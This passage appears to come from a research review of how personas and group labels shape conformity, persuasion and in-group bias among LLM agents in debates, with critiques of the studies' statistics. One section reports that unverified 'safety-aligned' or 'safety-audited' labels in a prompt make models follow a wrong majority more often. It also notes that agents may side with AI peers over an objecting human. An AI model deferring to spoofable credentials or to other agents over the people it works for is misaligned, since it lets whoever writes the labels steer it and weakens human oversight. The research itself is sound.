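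On this reading, GPT-4o yielded to an unlabelled peer 76% of the time when its own answer was right and 89% of the time when it was wrong. The corresponding rates were 28% and 54% for Gemini, and 40% and 74% for DeepSeek. These rates vary far more between models than between personas within any one model.

The labels changed the rates of helpful and harmful switches by about the same amount. With Gemini, changing the peer's label from White to Black made the listener abandon right answers more often (42.4% instead of 34.1%) and correct wrong ones more often (66.6% instead of 58.0%). Changing "man" to "woman" raised the two rates by 8.6 and 9.9 points, respectively. The belief model of Choi and colleagues predicts this pattern for a label that only adds weight to a peer's answer. Whether such a label improves a group's accuracy depends on how often the agents with that label are right.

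### Men, White personas and insistence

The claim about men has weaker support than the one about White personas. The man persona had the lowest trustworthiness of the five genders in four of the six combinations of model and task. The two exceptions were both on DeepSeek. In problem solving, the man persona scored highest, at 55.2%, and the woman persona lowest, at 52.6%. This 2.6-point gap could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek favours men, but it doesn't support the claim either. In persuasion, the non-binary persona scored lowest, just below the man.

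The abstract's claim about insistence holds in still fewer settings. It holds on Gemini in problem solving, where the man and White personas were the least insistent of their sets. In persuasion, however, the woman persona was the least insistent gender persona on both GPT-4o (30.1%) and Gemini (60.4%), and the White persona was the most insistent race persona on Gemini (69.1%). On GPT-4o in problem solving, the trans man and Black personas were the least insistent.

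A few of the printed averages are also wrong. The non-binary persona's insistence on Gemini in problem solving is printed as 45.6%, the lowest of the five, but the two figures it summarises average 52.0%, which would be the highest. The reported gap between genders is consistent with the corrected figure, so the error seems to affect only that cell.

### Pairs with the same persona

Li and colleagues next gave both agents personas and measured conformity, defined as the share of cases in which one agent adopts the other's position after a single round. In the persuasion task on GPT-4o, conformity ranged from 59.8% to 73.9% across pairs of gender personas. The effects of the personas' individual scores were roughly additive, so a persona with low insistence yielded most often to one with high trustworthiness.

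Agents also yielded more often to a peer with their own persona. In persuasion, conformity between agents with the same persona was 3.3 to 12.3 points above the average for all pairs on every model. The largest difference was for race on Gemini, at 46.0% against 33.7%. If that average includes same-persona pairs, as its description suggests, conformity between agents of different races was about 30%, or about 16 points lower than between agents of the same race.

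The pattern nearly vanishes in problem solving, where the difference averages 1.3 points. For race on Gemini it reverses, with same-race pairs conforming 2.5 points less than average. Shared identity may matter less when there is an argument to check. The wording of the prompts could also play a part, because an agent told it is a woman could read "the woman's answer" as its own. Group labels unrelated to the persona, like the arbitrary colours that Soffer and colleagues used, avoid that ambiguity.

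Li and colleagues always give their agents conflicting opening positions, so they can rule out similar starting views as the reason same-persona agents agree. *Persuasion at Play* (Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas, 2025) lets agents form their own first judgments, but it measures whether talking to one's own group does any harm. Two agents judge whether a rumour is true, read texts for and against it, try to persuade each other for two rounds and give a final verdict. The personas are female or male, young or old, and rural or urban, and each pair has either the same persona or opposite ones. The rumours come from a set of social media posts about news events, 116 of which were usable.

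Borah and colleagues report that same-group pairs behaved like an echo chamber. When people wrote the texts for and against, accuracy fell during the discussion, and it fell further in same-group pairs for five of the six groups. When a language model wrote the texts, accuracy rose, and it rose less in same-group pairs for four of the six. But the differences are small. Averaged over the three models (GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B), accuracy with human texts fell by 9.9 points in same-group pairs and 7.2 in mixed pairs, a difference of about three of the 116 rumours. With model-written texts, it rose by 11.7 points in same-group pairs and 12.4 in mixed pairs. The pattern also doesn't hold for every group on every model. With human texts, rural agents on GPT-3.5-turbo lost 15 points when paired with another rural agent and 30 when paired with an urban one.

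This kind of echo chamber could form without favouritism. Two copies of a model with the same persona are likely to make the same first mistake, which leaves no disagreement to prompt a correction. A pair with different personas might do better just because its members disagree more often at the start.

### More rounds and larger groups

Li and colleagues extended the persuasion debates to five rounds, where label and enactment effects mix, and tested only man/woman and White/Black pairs. By the fifth round on GPT-4o and Gemini, the success rate of Black persuaders with White persuadees was nearly 10 percentage points higher than that of White persuaders with Black persuadees. On DeepSeek, this gap widened from 20 points after one round to 24 after five.

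The single-round scores predict the results of the longer debates fairly well for GPT-4o and Gemini. Adding the Black and White personas' difference in trustworthiness to their difference in insistence gives an expected gap of about 13 points on GPT-4o and 11 on Gemini. Persuadees in the longer debates justified their stances, so the racial gap does not come only from asking for a verdict without reasons.

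Adding more persuaders with the same persona widened the gap on Gemini from 10 to 27 points. Each new persuader brings another argument under the same label, so a small advantage per message could accumulate.

In problem solving, half of the agents started with the right answer and half with the same wrong one, and each half had its own persona. After five rounds, groups adopted the woman's opening answer about 8 percentage points more often than the man's. In one published example, two Gemini agents debated how much lighter a proton-like particle would be if a symmetry of the strong nuclear force were exact. They settled on the woman's opening answer both when it was right and when it was wrong.

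In the first round of that example, each agent adopts the other's answer, so they still disagree. Their eventual agreement is therefore not simply a result of deference to the woman. Because both agents reply at the same time, they can swap answers whenever both are quick to yield. This probably explains why pairs using GPT-4o, the most compliant of the three models, reached a consensus in only 55% to 61% of cases, while groups of four did so 97% of the time.

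The clearest test of how personas affect accuracy keeps the opening answers the same and swaps the personas. The first number in each cell below is the accuracy when the White agents started with the right answer, and the second is the accuracy when the Black agents did. Both numbers cover only the groups that reached a consensus.

| Model | 2 agents | 4 agents | 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.7% → 66.7% | 56.7% → 68.3% | 58.6% → 67.9% |
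| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 50.5% → 67.3% | 68.4% → 58.5% | 71.3% → 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.1% → 76.1% | 62.5% → 74.2% | 67.5% → 73.7% |

On GPT-4o, groups of every size were about 10 points more accurate when the Black agents started out right than when the White agents did. On DeepSeek, the advantage was in the same direction but shrank from 15 points to 6. On Gemini, the effect reversed in the larger groups, which were 10 and 13 points more accurate when the White agents started out right. Each figure is based on about 400 consensus cases, so a difference of that size is unlikely to be chance.

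The biases persist across group sizes in the persuasion results, as Li and colleagues say, but not in these results. Gemini's two-agent scores don't predict the reversal. In pairs, the Black persona was both more trusted and more insistent, and its advantage in persuasion grew with group size. A correction based on the bias measured in pairs would therefore have made the bias worse in a group of six.

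### Whether personas change ability

A group might also follow one persona more because the model reasons better in that role. Li and colleagues argue against this explanation because accuracy on GPQA without any interaction was "relatively stable" across personas. They cite gender on Gemini, where accuracy varied by 2.2 points and trustworthiness by 10.8. But in three of the six comparisons, including both for DeepSeek, accuracy varied more than trustworthiness did in problem solving.

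DeepSeek's gender result fits the argument especially badly. Its accuracy under the gender personas differed from its accuracy with no persona by 18.0 points on average, although the five personas were within 4.4 points of one another. If that figure is correct, assigning DeepSeek any gender changed its accuracy far more than assigning it a race, which changed it by 4.3 points on average. The 18.0 could also be a misplaced decimal point, since 1.8 would be in line with the other entries.

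Personas could have large effects on DeepSeek-V3. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2026) gave the model demographic personas before tasks such as card games, household planning and database queries. Its card-game score was 71.2 with no persona, 77.0 as a White person and 45.0 as a person from Africa. On database queries, its scores with race and origin personas all stayed within about a point of the baseline. GPQA questions have little in common with card games, but a persona can evidently change how well this model does on some tasks.

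None of this undermines the trustworthiness scores, because the persona there is attached to a finished text. Ability does matter for insistence and for the longer debates, where an agent told to mirror the "knowledge and abilities" of its persona might reason worse as well as yield sooner.

### Judges, elections and newer models

Gender and race labels seem to have less effect when a model compares two answers. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to pick the better of two responses, added a sentence about each author, and then swapped the sentences. Swapping "male" and "female" changed how often the judges chose a given response by no more than 6 points, in no consistent direction. Swapping "Black" and "White" changed it by up to 8 points, and on GPT-4o by 1 point or less. Education labels moved some verdicts by as much as 74 points,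 so the added sentences could influence the judges.

GPT-4o yielded to Black persuaders 11 points more often than to White ones in the persuasion task, but the same labels barely affected its decisions as a judge. A judge sees both labels at once, which may make it obvious that race should not decide the verdict, whereas a persuadee in a single-round test sees only one. The tests also cover different subjects. With 100 pairs of responses per dataset, Marioriyad and colleagues could have missed an effect of a few points.

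Removing the labels does not always make the outcome fairer. In *To Mask or to Mirror*, Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) had 187 groups of four people hold a discussion and elect a leader, under either their real identities or animal aliases. They then gave models the participants' profiles and discussion transcripts, and had the models repeat the election. People elected men in 65% of groups when identities were visible and 55% when they were hidden, although men were no better at the task. Claude Haiku 3.5 showed the opposite pattern, electing men in 57% of groups when identities were visible and 73% when they were hidden. Qian and colleagues suggest that visible gender prompts Claude to correct for bias, and that without it the model relies on male-coded cues such as confidence. The anonymization was only partial, because each simulated voter still had its own gender persona under the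 aliases.

Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, also varied whether agents knew one another's gender. Female Republican agents on Llama 3.2 took more moderate positions when they knew that their two opponents were men. This result is suggestive at most, because the study ran ten debates per setting, tested many combinations of topic and gender, and did not fix the opening statements. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) reports that a persona's sex, age, culture and class affect who persuades whom in moral debates.

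Li and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. For newer models, the nearest evidence comes from agents making decisions alone. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's choices under different demographic personas in 306 everyday scenarios, then repeated the comparison on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max. The differences between groups had the same direction as GPT-5.4's in 92.8% of cases on Gemini and 94.1% on Qwen. On all three models, for example, non-binary personas tended to choose the more private option. Demographic personas therefore still change recent models' choices, in much the same way across developers. However, a model could show these enactment effects without giving more weight to one group's arguments than to another's.

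## Shared group labels and similar personas

An agent that yields more often to a peer with its own persona may be mistaking the peer's answer for its own. Soffer and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by numbering the peers and giving each a group label, as in "Participant 3 (AI assistant)". On average, the models they tested adopted a unanimous wrong answer 13.3% of the time when nobody had a label, 16.7% when the peers shared the model's group, and 7.6% when the peers belonged to another group.

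These figures come from models that answered immediately after seeing a list of answers without explanations. When the same models reasoned first, the gap between the two groups shrank by about three quarters, which matters a good deal for how far the result applies to debates.

### Seven peers who are always wrong

Soffer and colleagues test 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first answers multiple-choice questions alone, and the researchers drop the ones it gets wrong. In a new conversation, the model receives the same question followed by the answers of seven scripted participants, who all pick the same wrong letter, and replies with a single letter. Conformity is the share of these trials in which the model gives the participants' wrong answer, so switching to a third answer doesn't count. The nine tasks include science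 questions, logic puzzles about the order of up to seven objects, and a text version of Asch's line test that draws the lines as rows of equals signs.

The participants give no reasons, and the model does not see its own earlier answer, so persuasive arguments and a tendency to stick to an earlier answer cannot affect the result.

Each cell below shows the conformity rate and, in brackets, its change in percentage points from the 13.3% rate without labels. Changes marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

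| Groups | In-group majority | Out-group majority |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4% (+3.1) | 4.2% (−9.1) |
| AI or human | 17.4% (+4.2) | 11.8% (−1.4, n.s.) |
| Own model family or GPT | 16.4% (+3.1, n.s.) | 6.9% (−6.4) |
| Average | 16.7% (+3.5) | 7.6% (−5.6) |

The evidence that an in-group majority raises conformity is fairly weak. Soffer and colleagues did not correct their significance tests for the number of comparisons, and the result for colours (p = 0.036) would not be significant after a standard correction for three tests. Llama-3.2-3B also has a large influence on the averages. It conformed 40.8% of the time without labels, while no other model exceeded 16.9%, and it conformed less under every kind of label. Without this model, the in-group increases are 3.8 to 4.6 points, and all three are significant.

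The direct comparison between in-group and out-group majorities is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on the unlabelled condition. The gap averages 9.1 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 11.5) and is significant for each kind of group, including AI versus human majorities, where it is 5.6 points. Soffer and colleagues describe humans as an exception, an out-group that models do not discount, because conformity to a human majority was close to the unlabelled baseline. They suggest that training models to defer to people could explain this. But they point out that models may assume the unlabelled participants in a "study" are human, in which case the human label would add nothing to the baseline and the exception would disappear.

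Only the colour test isolates group membership, and it produced the largest gap, at 12.2 points. In the other two tests, the listener was never a human or a GPT model, so a general preference for AI answers or a distrust of GPT could produce the same result.

### One correct peer

Soffer and colleagues next had the fourth of the seven participants give the right answer. In one example, a student proposes that a plant's growth will be proportional to its daily light, and the model has to classify the proposal. Six AI assistants call it a theory, while one human participant correctly calls it a hypothesis.

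Asch's participants conformed far less when one other person gave the right answer. Without labels, a single correct peer barely changed the models' average conformity, which went from 13.3% to 14.1%. It fell slightly in all four models with at least 27 billion parameters but rose in five of the smaller ones. In models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, conformity fell mostly as the wrong answer lost its majority, from 13.5% with one correct peer to 6.0% with three and 2.9% with four.

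With labels, the effect of a correct peer depended on its group:

| Wrong majority | No correct peer | Correct in-group peer | Correct out-group peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Out-group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

The prompts behind the 16.4% and 21.4% in the top row contain identical answers and differ only in the group label beside one participant. Models were more likely to give the majority's wrong answer when the correct peer was an outsider than when that peer belonged to the group or when nobody disagreed. With an outsider, the rate was 22.5% for colours, 20.0% for a human among AI assistants and 21.6% for a GPT model among models of the listener's own family.

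Giving outsiders less weight would not explain this result. In the urn model that Choi and colleagues use, seven in-group peers add seven equal weights to the wrong answer. Replacing one of them with a correct outsider leaves six, so the wrong answer's share should fall slightly even if the outsider's answer has no weight. The share would rise only if the outsider's support counted against the right answer, or if the contrast between the two labels made the model rely more heavily on its own group. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

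### Reasoning before answering

Soffer and colleagues repeated the tests with an instruction to explain the reasoning before answering. Without group labels, conformity halved from 13.3% to 6.7%. With labels, it was 8.1% for an in-group majority and 5.6% for an out-group majority. Neither rate differs significantly from 6.7%, and the researchers conclude that the majority's identity largely stops mattering.

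Their own direct comparison contradicts this. The two rates lie on opposite sides of the baseline, and the 2.4-point gap between them is significant (p = 0.001, confidence interval 1.2 to 3.7). The gap was 3.2 points for colours and 3.3 for model families. Only the 0.8-point gap between AI and human majorities could easily be due to chance. Reasoning reduced but did not remove the label effect.

Reasoning before replying did remove the harm from a correct outsider. Conformity to an in-group majority was 8.0% with a correct out-group peer and 8.1% with none. When the majority consisted of AI assistants, a correct human raised conformity from 17.4% to 20.0% if models replied at once, but lowered it from 8.1% to 6.9% if they reasoned first. Soffer and colleagues warn that an AI agent might side with several AI reviewers over a human who objects, but their evidence supports this only for models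 that reply without reasoning. They note that such models may be common because operators often limit reasoning to save money.

A correct in-group peer still lowered conformity to an out-group majority, from 5.6% to 3.9%. This makes sense if the model gives slightly more weight to its own group, which was right in this case.

### Safety credentials

In another set of tests, the labels described safety credentials. One version divided participants into "safety-aligned" and "unaligned" systems, and the other into "safety-audited" and "unaudited" agents. Soffer and colleagues also varied what the prompt told the model about itself, which let them separate the effect of the credential itself from the effect of sharing it. The table averages the two versions, and all the models replied without reasoning.

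| What the model is told about itself | Majority with credential | Majority without |
|---|---|---|
| It has the credential | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| Nothing | 19.6% | 6.2% |
| It lacks the credential | 18.9% | 11.8% |

When the model had no stated group (middle row), conformity was 19.6% if the wrong majority had the credential and 6.2% if it did not, compared with 13.3% for unlabelled peers. For the "safety-aligned" wording alone, the rates were 19.2% and 4.4%.

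Models conformed about 14 percentage points more on average when the majority was audited, and about 7 points more when they shared the majority's audit status. Unaudited models still followed an audited majority more often than an unaudited one, so the credential outweighed shared status when the two conflicted. Shared status had little effect when the majority was audited, with audited models conforming 24.1% of the time and unaudited models 22.9%.

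Averaged over the models and both versions, the rate was highest, at 35.8%, when the model and the wrong majority had the credential and the one correct peer lacked it.

Some distrust of an "unaligned" system is reasonable, because it might mislead on purpose. But the model had already solved each question alone, and a safety audit has no obvious relevance to ordering objects in a logic puzzle. The prompt also gave no proof of the credential. Anyone who can write the labels could therefore gain influence over such a model, so Soffer and colleagues recommend authenticating agents outside the prompt. They did not test whether reasoning weakens the effect of credentials as it weakens the effect of group labels.

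### A similar peer against a dissimilar one

In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent two peers with different answers, one with a persona like its own and one without. This let the agent choose whom to follow, which a unanimous majority does not. The researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B on reasoning and knowledge questions.

The subject's persona comes from a public collection of invented Americans. A language model writes six variants of it, from "completely unrelated" (similarity 0) to "almost same" (similarity 1). The similar peer gets a variant with a similarity of at least 0.6, and the dissimilar peer gets one with at most 0.4. The persona distance is the difference between these two scores and ranges from 0.2 to 1.

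The subject first answers alone. It then reads a one-sentence description of each peer and the peer's answer, in random order, and must reply without reasoning. Lei and colleagues define three measures:

- TDR-I, the truth deviation rate for the in-group, is the probability that the subject gives the similar peer's answer when that answer is wrong.
- TDR-O is the corresponding probability for the dissimilar peer.
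- The Tribe Coefficient is TDR-I minus TDR-O.

Suppose both peers are wrong on 100 questions, and the subject adopts the similar peer's answer on 25 of them and the dissimilar peer's on 10. The Tribe Coefficient is then 15 points. It would also be 15 if the counts were 45 and 30, so the coefficient measures favouritism, not how often the subject is misled.

When both peers were wrong, favouritism increased with persona distance. The table gives the coefficients in percentage points for MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions:

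| Persona distance | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3 | 5.1 | 12.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 16.0 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | −2.7 | 16.1 | 28.9 | 35.5 |

Across the six datasets with detailed results, the average coefficient was 4.4 at the smallest distance and 29.9 at the largest. The overall trend is clear, because the coefficient was highest at the largest distance in all 18 combinations of model and dataset. However, it rose at every step in only 4 of them, although Lei and colleagues call the increase monotonic. Nine of the 90 values are negative, all at the two smallest distances.

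The paper says its measures cover only questions the subject answered correctly alone, but its GPQA figures suggest otherwise. For all three models, the figures at the five distances match fractions with denominators of 23, 52, 49, 51 and 23. These add up to 198, the number of questions in GPQA's Diamond subset, and three models of such different ability would not all have solved every question. The coefficients therefore seem to include questions the subject could not answer, where following a similar peer means choosing between two guesses rather than giving up a right answer.

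This also affects how to interpret another of their results. Across 57 MMLU subjects, the coefficient was higher where the model's unaided accuracy was lower (r = −0.70). Lei and colleagues conclude that agents fall back on identity when a task is difficult. But if the coefficient covers every question, it would also be higher in difficult subjects simply because the agent guesses more answers. Soffer and colleagues, who exclude unsolved questions, still found that each model tended to conform most on the tasks that other models found hardest.

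### Identical answers from one peer

When two peers give different wrong answers, one answer may be more tempting than the other. In a second test, Lei and colleagues showed the subject a single peer with a wrong answer, and attributed the same answer to either a similar or a dissimilar persona. Subjects gave that answer more often when it was attributed to the similar persona in all 18 combinations, by 5.0 points on average. The gap averaged 6.9 points for GPT-4o, 5.1 for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.0 for Qwen3-8B.

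The increase in errors over the subject's unaided performance is a better measure of harm because it excludes questions the subject would have got wrong anyway. This increase was 3.4 points larger with a similar peer than with a dissimilar one. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o's error rate rose by 20.1 points after a similar peer's wrong answer and by 14.2 after a dissimilar peer's. Most of the increase thus came from the wrong answer itself, and a similar persona added to it.

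These single-peer differences are much smaller than the coefficients for two peers at the largest distance, partly because they average over all distances. Choosing between two peers may also make their personas more noticeable, as the contrast between group labels may have done in the tests with a correct outsider.

The personas may convey expertise as well as similarity. In the sample prompt, the subject is a software engineer, the similar peer is a data scientist, and the dissimilar peer is an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. Any listener might reasonably trust the data scientist more on a technical question. An experimenter could test this by keeping the same two peers and making the subject an artist. If the subject then favored the artist, similarity would be the cause. At a similarity of 1, the subject might also mistake the peer's nearly identical description for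 its own, and Batra and colleagues found that models give extra weight to text labelled as their own.

### When the dissimilar peer is right

Lei and colleagues also tested cases where one of the two peers was correct, which Soffer and colleagues did not include in their main design. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro at the smallest and largest persona distances.

| Model and distance | Both peers wrong | Only dissimilar peer right | Only similar peer right |
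|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 0.2 | 60.5% | 71.9% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o, 1.0 | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 0.2 | 71.0% | 71.9% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 1.0 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, 0.2 | 29.5% | 65.2% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, 1.0 | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

At the largest distance, GPT-4o was 29 points more accurate when the similar peer had the right answer than when the dissimilar peer did. At the smallest distance, the difference was 1 point. Lei and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignore correct answers from dissimilar peers. This fits DeepSeek's results, since its accuracy at the largest distance was about the same whether the dissimilar peer was right or wrong. GPT-4o gained 5 points from a correct dissimilar peer, and Qwen gained 22.

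The favouritism did not lower accuracy overall. Averaged over the cases where one peer or the other was right, GPT-4o scored about 72% at both the smallest and the largest distance, while DeepSeek rose from 72% to 73% and Qwen from 63% to 68%. An agent that favours similar peers accepts more corrections from them and fewer from dissimilar peers, and these effects can cancel if both kinds of peer are right equally often. The bias lowers accuracy when the similar peers are less reliable, which an average over balanced cases would not show.

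Lei and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro with groups of four peers. In every mix they tested, similar peers with a wrong answer misled the subject more than dissimilar ones did, even when one similar peer was wrong and the three dissimilar peers were right. In the colour and credential experiments, by contrast, the smaller models mostly followed the majority when nobody had a label. Detailed personas may reduce the majority's influence more than those unlabelled results would suggest, although Soffer and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, so the models differ too.

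### Hiding the personas or telling agents to ignore them

When Lei and colleagues replaced both descriptions with "Anonymous Agent 1" and "Anonymous Agent 2", the Tribe Coefficient moved close to zero on all three models. They present this as confirmation that identity cues cause the bias. But the peers' order was random and both stated their answers in the same stock sentence, so the subject could not tell which peer was similar to it. As with Choi and colleagues' anonymous prompt, the measure had to average about zero whatever the subject chose. The result confirms that nothing else in the prompt revealed the peers' identities, but the single-peer test is better evidence that personas change the response.

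They then left the personas visible and tried three changes to the prompt, using GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro:

- The identity-blind instruction tells the agent to keep its persona but judge each answer only on whether it is correct, and not let similarity to a peer affect that judgement.
- Structured counterfactual reasoning has the agent list reasons why each peer might be wrong, then reasons why each might be right, before it decides.
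- The heterogeneous perspective ensemble has the agent simulate a logician and a sceptic, then weigh their views with those of the two peers.

All three methods reduced the coefficient. The identity-blind instruction worked best, followed by counterfactual reasoning and then the ensemble. The identity-blind instruction also needs the least extra computation, because it adds only a few sentences to the prompt and no extra steps. But the ranking comes from one model and one dataset, and the methods overlap. The last step of counterfactual reasoning also includes an instruction to look beyond "who said what", so its effect does not come from reasoning alone.

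The coefficient can fall without the agent making fewer errors. An agent that adopted each peer's wrong answer 20% of the time would have a coefficient of zero, and so would an agent that never adopted a wrong answer from either peer. To show that the instruction improves judgement, researchers would also need to show that the agent rejects more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. The instruction also requires the designer to know which cue to warn about, whereas hiding the labels works even for cues nobody has thought to test.

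### From a single reply to a debate

In both sets of experiments, the listener replied once to scripted peers who gave no arguments. Agents in a debate read their peers' arguments, usually see their own earlier answer, and can revise it several times. Their peers also respond to them and are sometimes right.

The finding most likely to carry over to debate is that agents follow peers from their own group more readily than outsiders. It appeared with both arbitrary colours and detailed personas, and on different models. The effect was 9.1 points without reasoning and 2.4 with it, and in a debate it is probably closer to 2.4. In Li and colleagues' experiments, where listeners read full responses, sharing a persona mattered much less for science questions than for political and ethical claims, so shared identity may have more influence in debates about matters of opinion.

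The harm done by a correct outsider is much less likely to carry over, because it disappeared when the models explained their reasoning. The large Tribe Coefficients would probably shrink too, because Lei and colleagues' standard prompt forbade reasoning, but their experiments don't show by how much.

Repeated interaction could have the opposite effect. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, divided 20 agents into two groups with the invented names Kappa and Tilon and ran 500-turn simulations. On each turn, one agent chose how to treat another, for example by complimenting, criticising or cooperating with it, and the simulation updated their trust in each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents trusted the two groups equally when the labels were hidden, but when the labels were visible, agents running on each of the six models tested (7 to 12 billion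 parameters) came to trust their own group more, by 0.014 to 0.100.

The gap was still growing at the end, and showing the labels just twice per turn was enough to produce it. Some of the growth was built into the simulation, though, because a friendly act raised trust on both sides and each agent saw its current trust scores before it acted. A debate has no such scores unless its designer adds them. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) reports that another 2026 study by Lee, *Toward a Social Psychology of AI*, also found a bias towards arbitrary groups. Caticha and colleagues' own simulations show how a bias in individual learners can divide a whole population into hostile camps.

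A bare group label may have no effect on newer models. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) had agents divide ten points between a member of their own arbitrary group and an outsider. On GPT-4.1-mini, the label alone gave the in-group member 6.2 more points than the outsider when the agent could not keep any points, but only 1.8 more when it could. On GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, the label shifted the division by less than half a point, whether or not the agent could keep points.

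Chen then gave the agents a scripted history in which each group had favoured its own members. Astra and Sonnet favoured their own group by 5.6 and 5.7 points, but Opus did so by only 0.8. When the history showed the agent's group favouring the other group, all three models favoured outsiders. Astra also gave more to an outsider who had been generous to it than to a group member who had been stingy. The agents were dividing points rather than judging answers, but a debate transcript also records how agents treated one another. If the agents in one group kept siding together in the early rounds, a model that had ignored the labels at first might start to follow them. Even then, a peer's own record of being right might matter more than its group.

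## Political and personality personas in moral debates

A political outlook or a personality gives an agent something new to argue, unlike an arbitrary group label. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, presented at EMNLP in November 2025) tested both kinds of persona on everyday moral disputes. Agents with libertarian-left views or open personalities reached agreement more often than others. It is much less clear whether these agents persuaded their opponents or gave in to them.

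### 131 dilemmas and 500 personas

The dilemmas come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. All 131 are about relationships, and human annotators split evenly on each one. Agents rate each dilemma on a five-point scale, from 1 (the poster is strongly to blame) to 5 (the other people are strongly to blame).

Each persona combines an age, a gender, a country, a social class, a political ideology and a personality. The four ideologies are the libertarian and authoritarian versions of left and right. In each personality, one of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) is high or low and the others are neutral. Liu and colleagues drew 500 personas at random from the 10,800 possible combinations.

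For each dilemma, the researchers picked ten pairs of personas that had given conflicting ratings alone, which makes 1,310 debates per model. The two agents take turns for up to five rounds, and each gives a new rating after every turn. According to the prompt, they may keep or change their rating, and "intellectual honesty matters more than consistency". The models are GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B.

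### Agreeing and winning

The consensus rate is the share of a persona's debates that end with both agents giving the same rating. The self-alignment rate is the share in which the persona's final rating matches its first. Liu and colleagues also call this the "win rate", but a debate can count as a win even if the persona didn't persuade the other agent.

Suppose an accommodating persona and a stubborn one each take part in ten debates:

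| | Accommodating | Stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent adopts its rating | 2 | 3 |
| It adopts the opponent's rating | 7 | 0 |
| Both keep their own ratings | 1 | 7 |
| Consensus rate | 90% | 30% |
| Self-alignment rate | 30% | 100% |

The accommodating persona nearly always reaches agreement but seldom gets its way. The stubborn persona has a perfect self-alignment rate, although it persuaded only one more opponent. If two agents start at 2 and 4 and compromise on 3, they reach a consensus, but neither gets its original position.

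Agreement also limits the average self-alignment rate. Two agents that start with different ratings and end with the same one can't both have kept their initial rating, so if 90% of debates end in consensus, the average self-alignment rate is at most 55%.

The paper exists in two versions, which differ on which personas win. In one, libertarian-left personas have the highest consensus and win rates and need fewer turns to agree, while both authoritarian personas argue for longer with less success. Disagreeable personas have low consensus and win rates. In the other version, Liu and colleagues observe that the personas with higher consensus rates "tend to be more easily persuaded". The abstract in the conference's online archive reports only higher consensus for liberal and open personas, which is the safer claim.

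It also fits a 2024 experiment, cited in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025), in which easy-going agents reached consensus more readily. Small differences between personalities would mean little in any case, because each of the ten profiles appears in about 260 debates per model, which gives a rate near 50% a margin of error of roughly six points.

### How the personas changed the arguments

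Liu and colleagues had a language model score each agent's reasoning for appeals to credibility or authority, to emotion, and to logic. Higher scores mean stronger appeals. Each cell gives the average score for the first turn, then the last.

| Persona | Authority | Emotion | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian-left | 2.58 → 2.38 | 3.22 → 3.03 | 3.32 → 3.23 |
| Libertarian-right | 2.52 → 2.30 | 2.81 → 2.55 | 3.52 → 3.41 |
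| Authoritarian-left | 2.61 → 2.50 | 3.13 → 2.87 | 3.34 → 3.26 |
| Authoritarian-right | 2.64 → 2.57 | 2.84 → 2.56 | 3.42 → 3.41 |
| High agreeableness | 2.93 → 2.96 | 3.43 → 3.40 | 3.30 → 3.06 |
| Low agreeableness | 1.95 → 1.50 | 2.69 → 2.27 | 3.43 → 3.22 |
| High openness | 2.73 → 2.55 | 3.14 → 2.99 | 3.38 → 3.41 |
| Low openness | 2.72 → 2.66 | 2.77 → 2.43 | 3.40 → 3.40 |

Liu and colleagues contrast the emotional appeals of libertarian-left personas with authoritarian appeals to authority. In these scores, though, the difference in emotion is between left and right. The authoritarian-left persona opened with nearly as much emotion as the libertarian-left one, so emotion is unlikely to explain why the authoritarian-left persona did worse in the debates. Appeals to authority differ little between ideologies.

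Personality made a bigger difference. Disagreeable agents scored about a point lower than agreeable ones on authority and 0.7 lower on emotion. This isn't surprising, since their instructions describe "a person of distrust, immorality, selfishness, competition, arrogance, and apathy". The agreeable persona's description, a great listener who puts others first, is close to an instruction to yield.

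The openness descriptions are a more serious problem. The prompt for a highly open agent includes "Your intellect is sharp and your views are liberal", while the prompt for its opposite describes it as lacking intellect and tending to be conservative. These prompts change the agents' politics and supposed intelligence as well as their openness, so the success of open personas is not independent evidence about personality.

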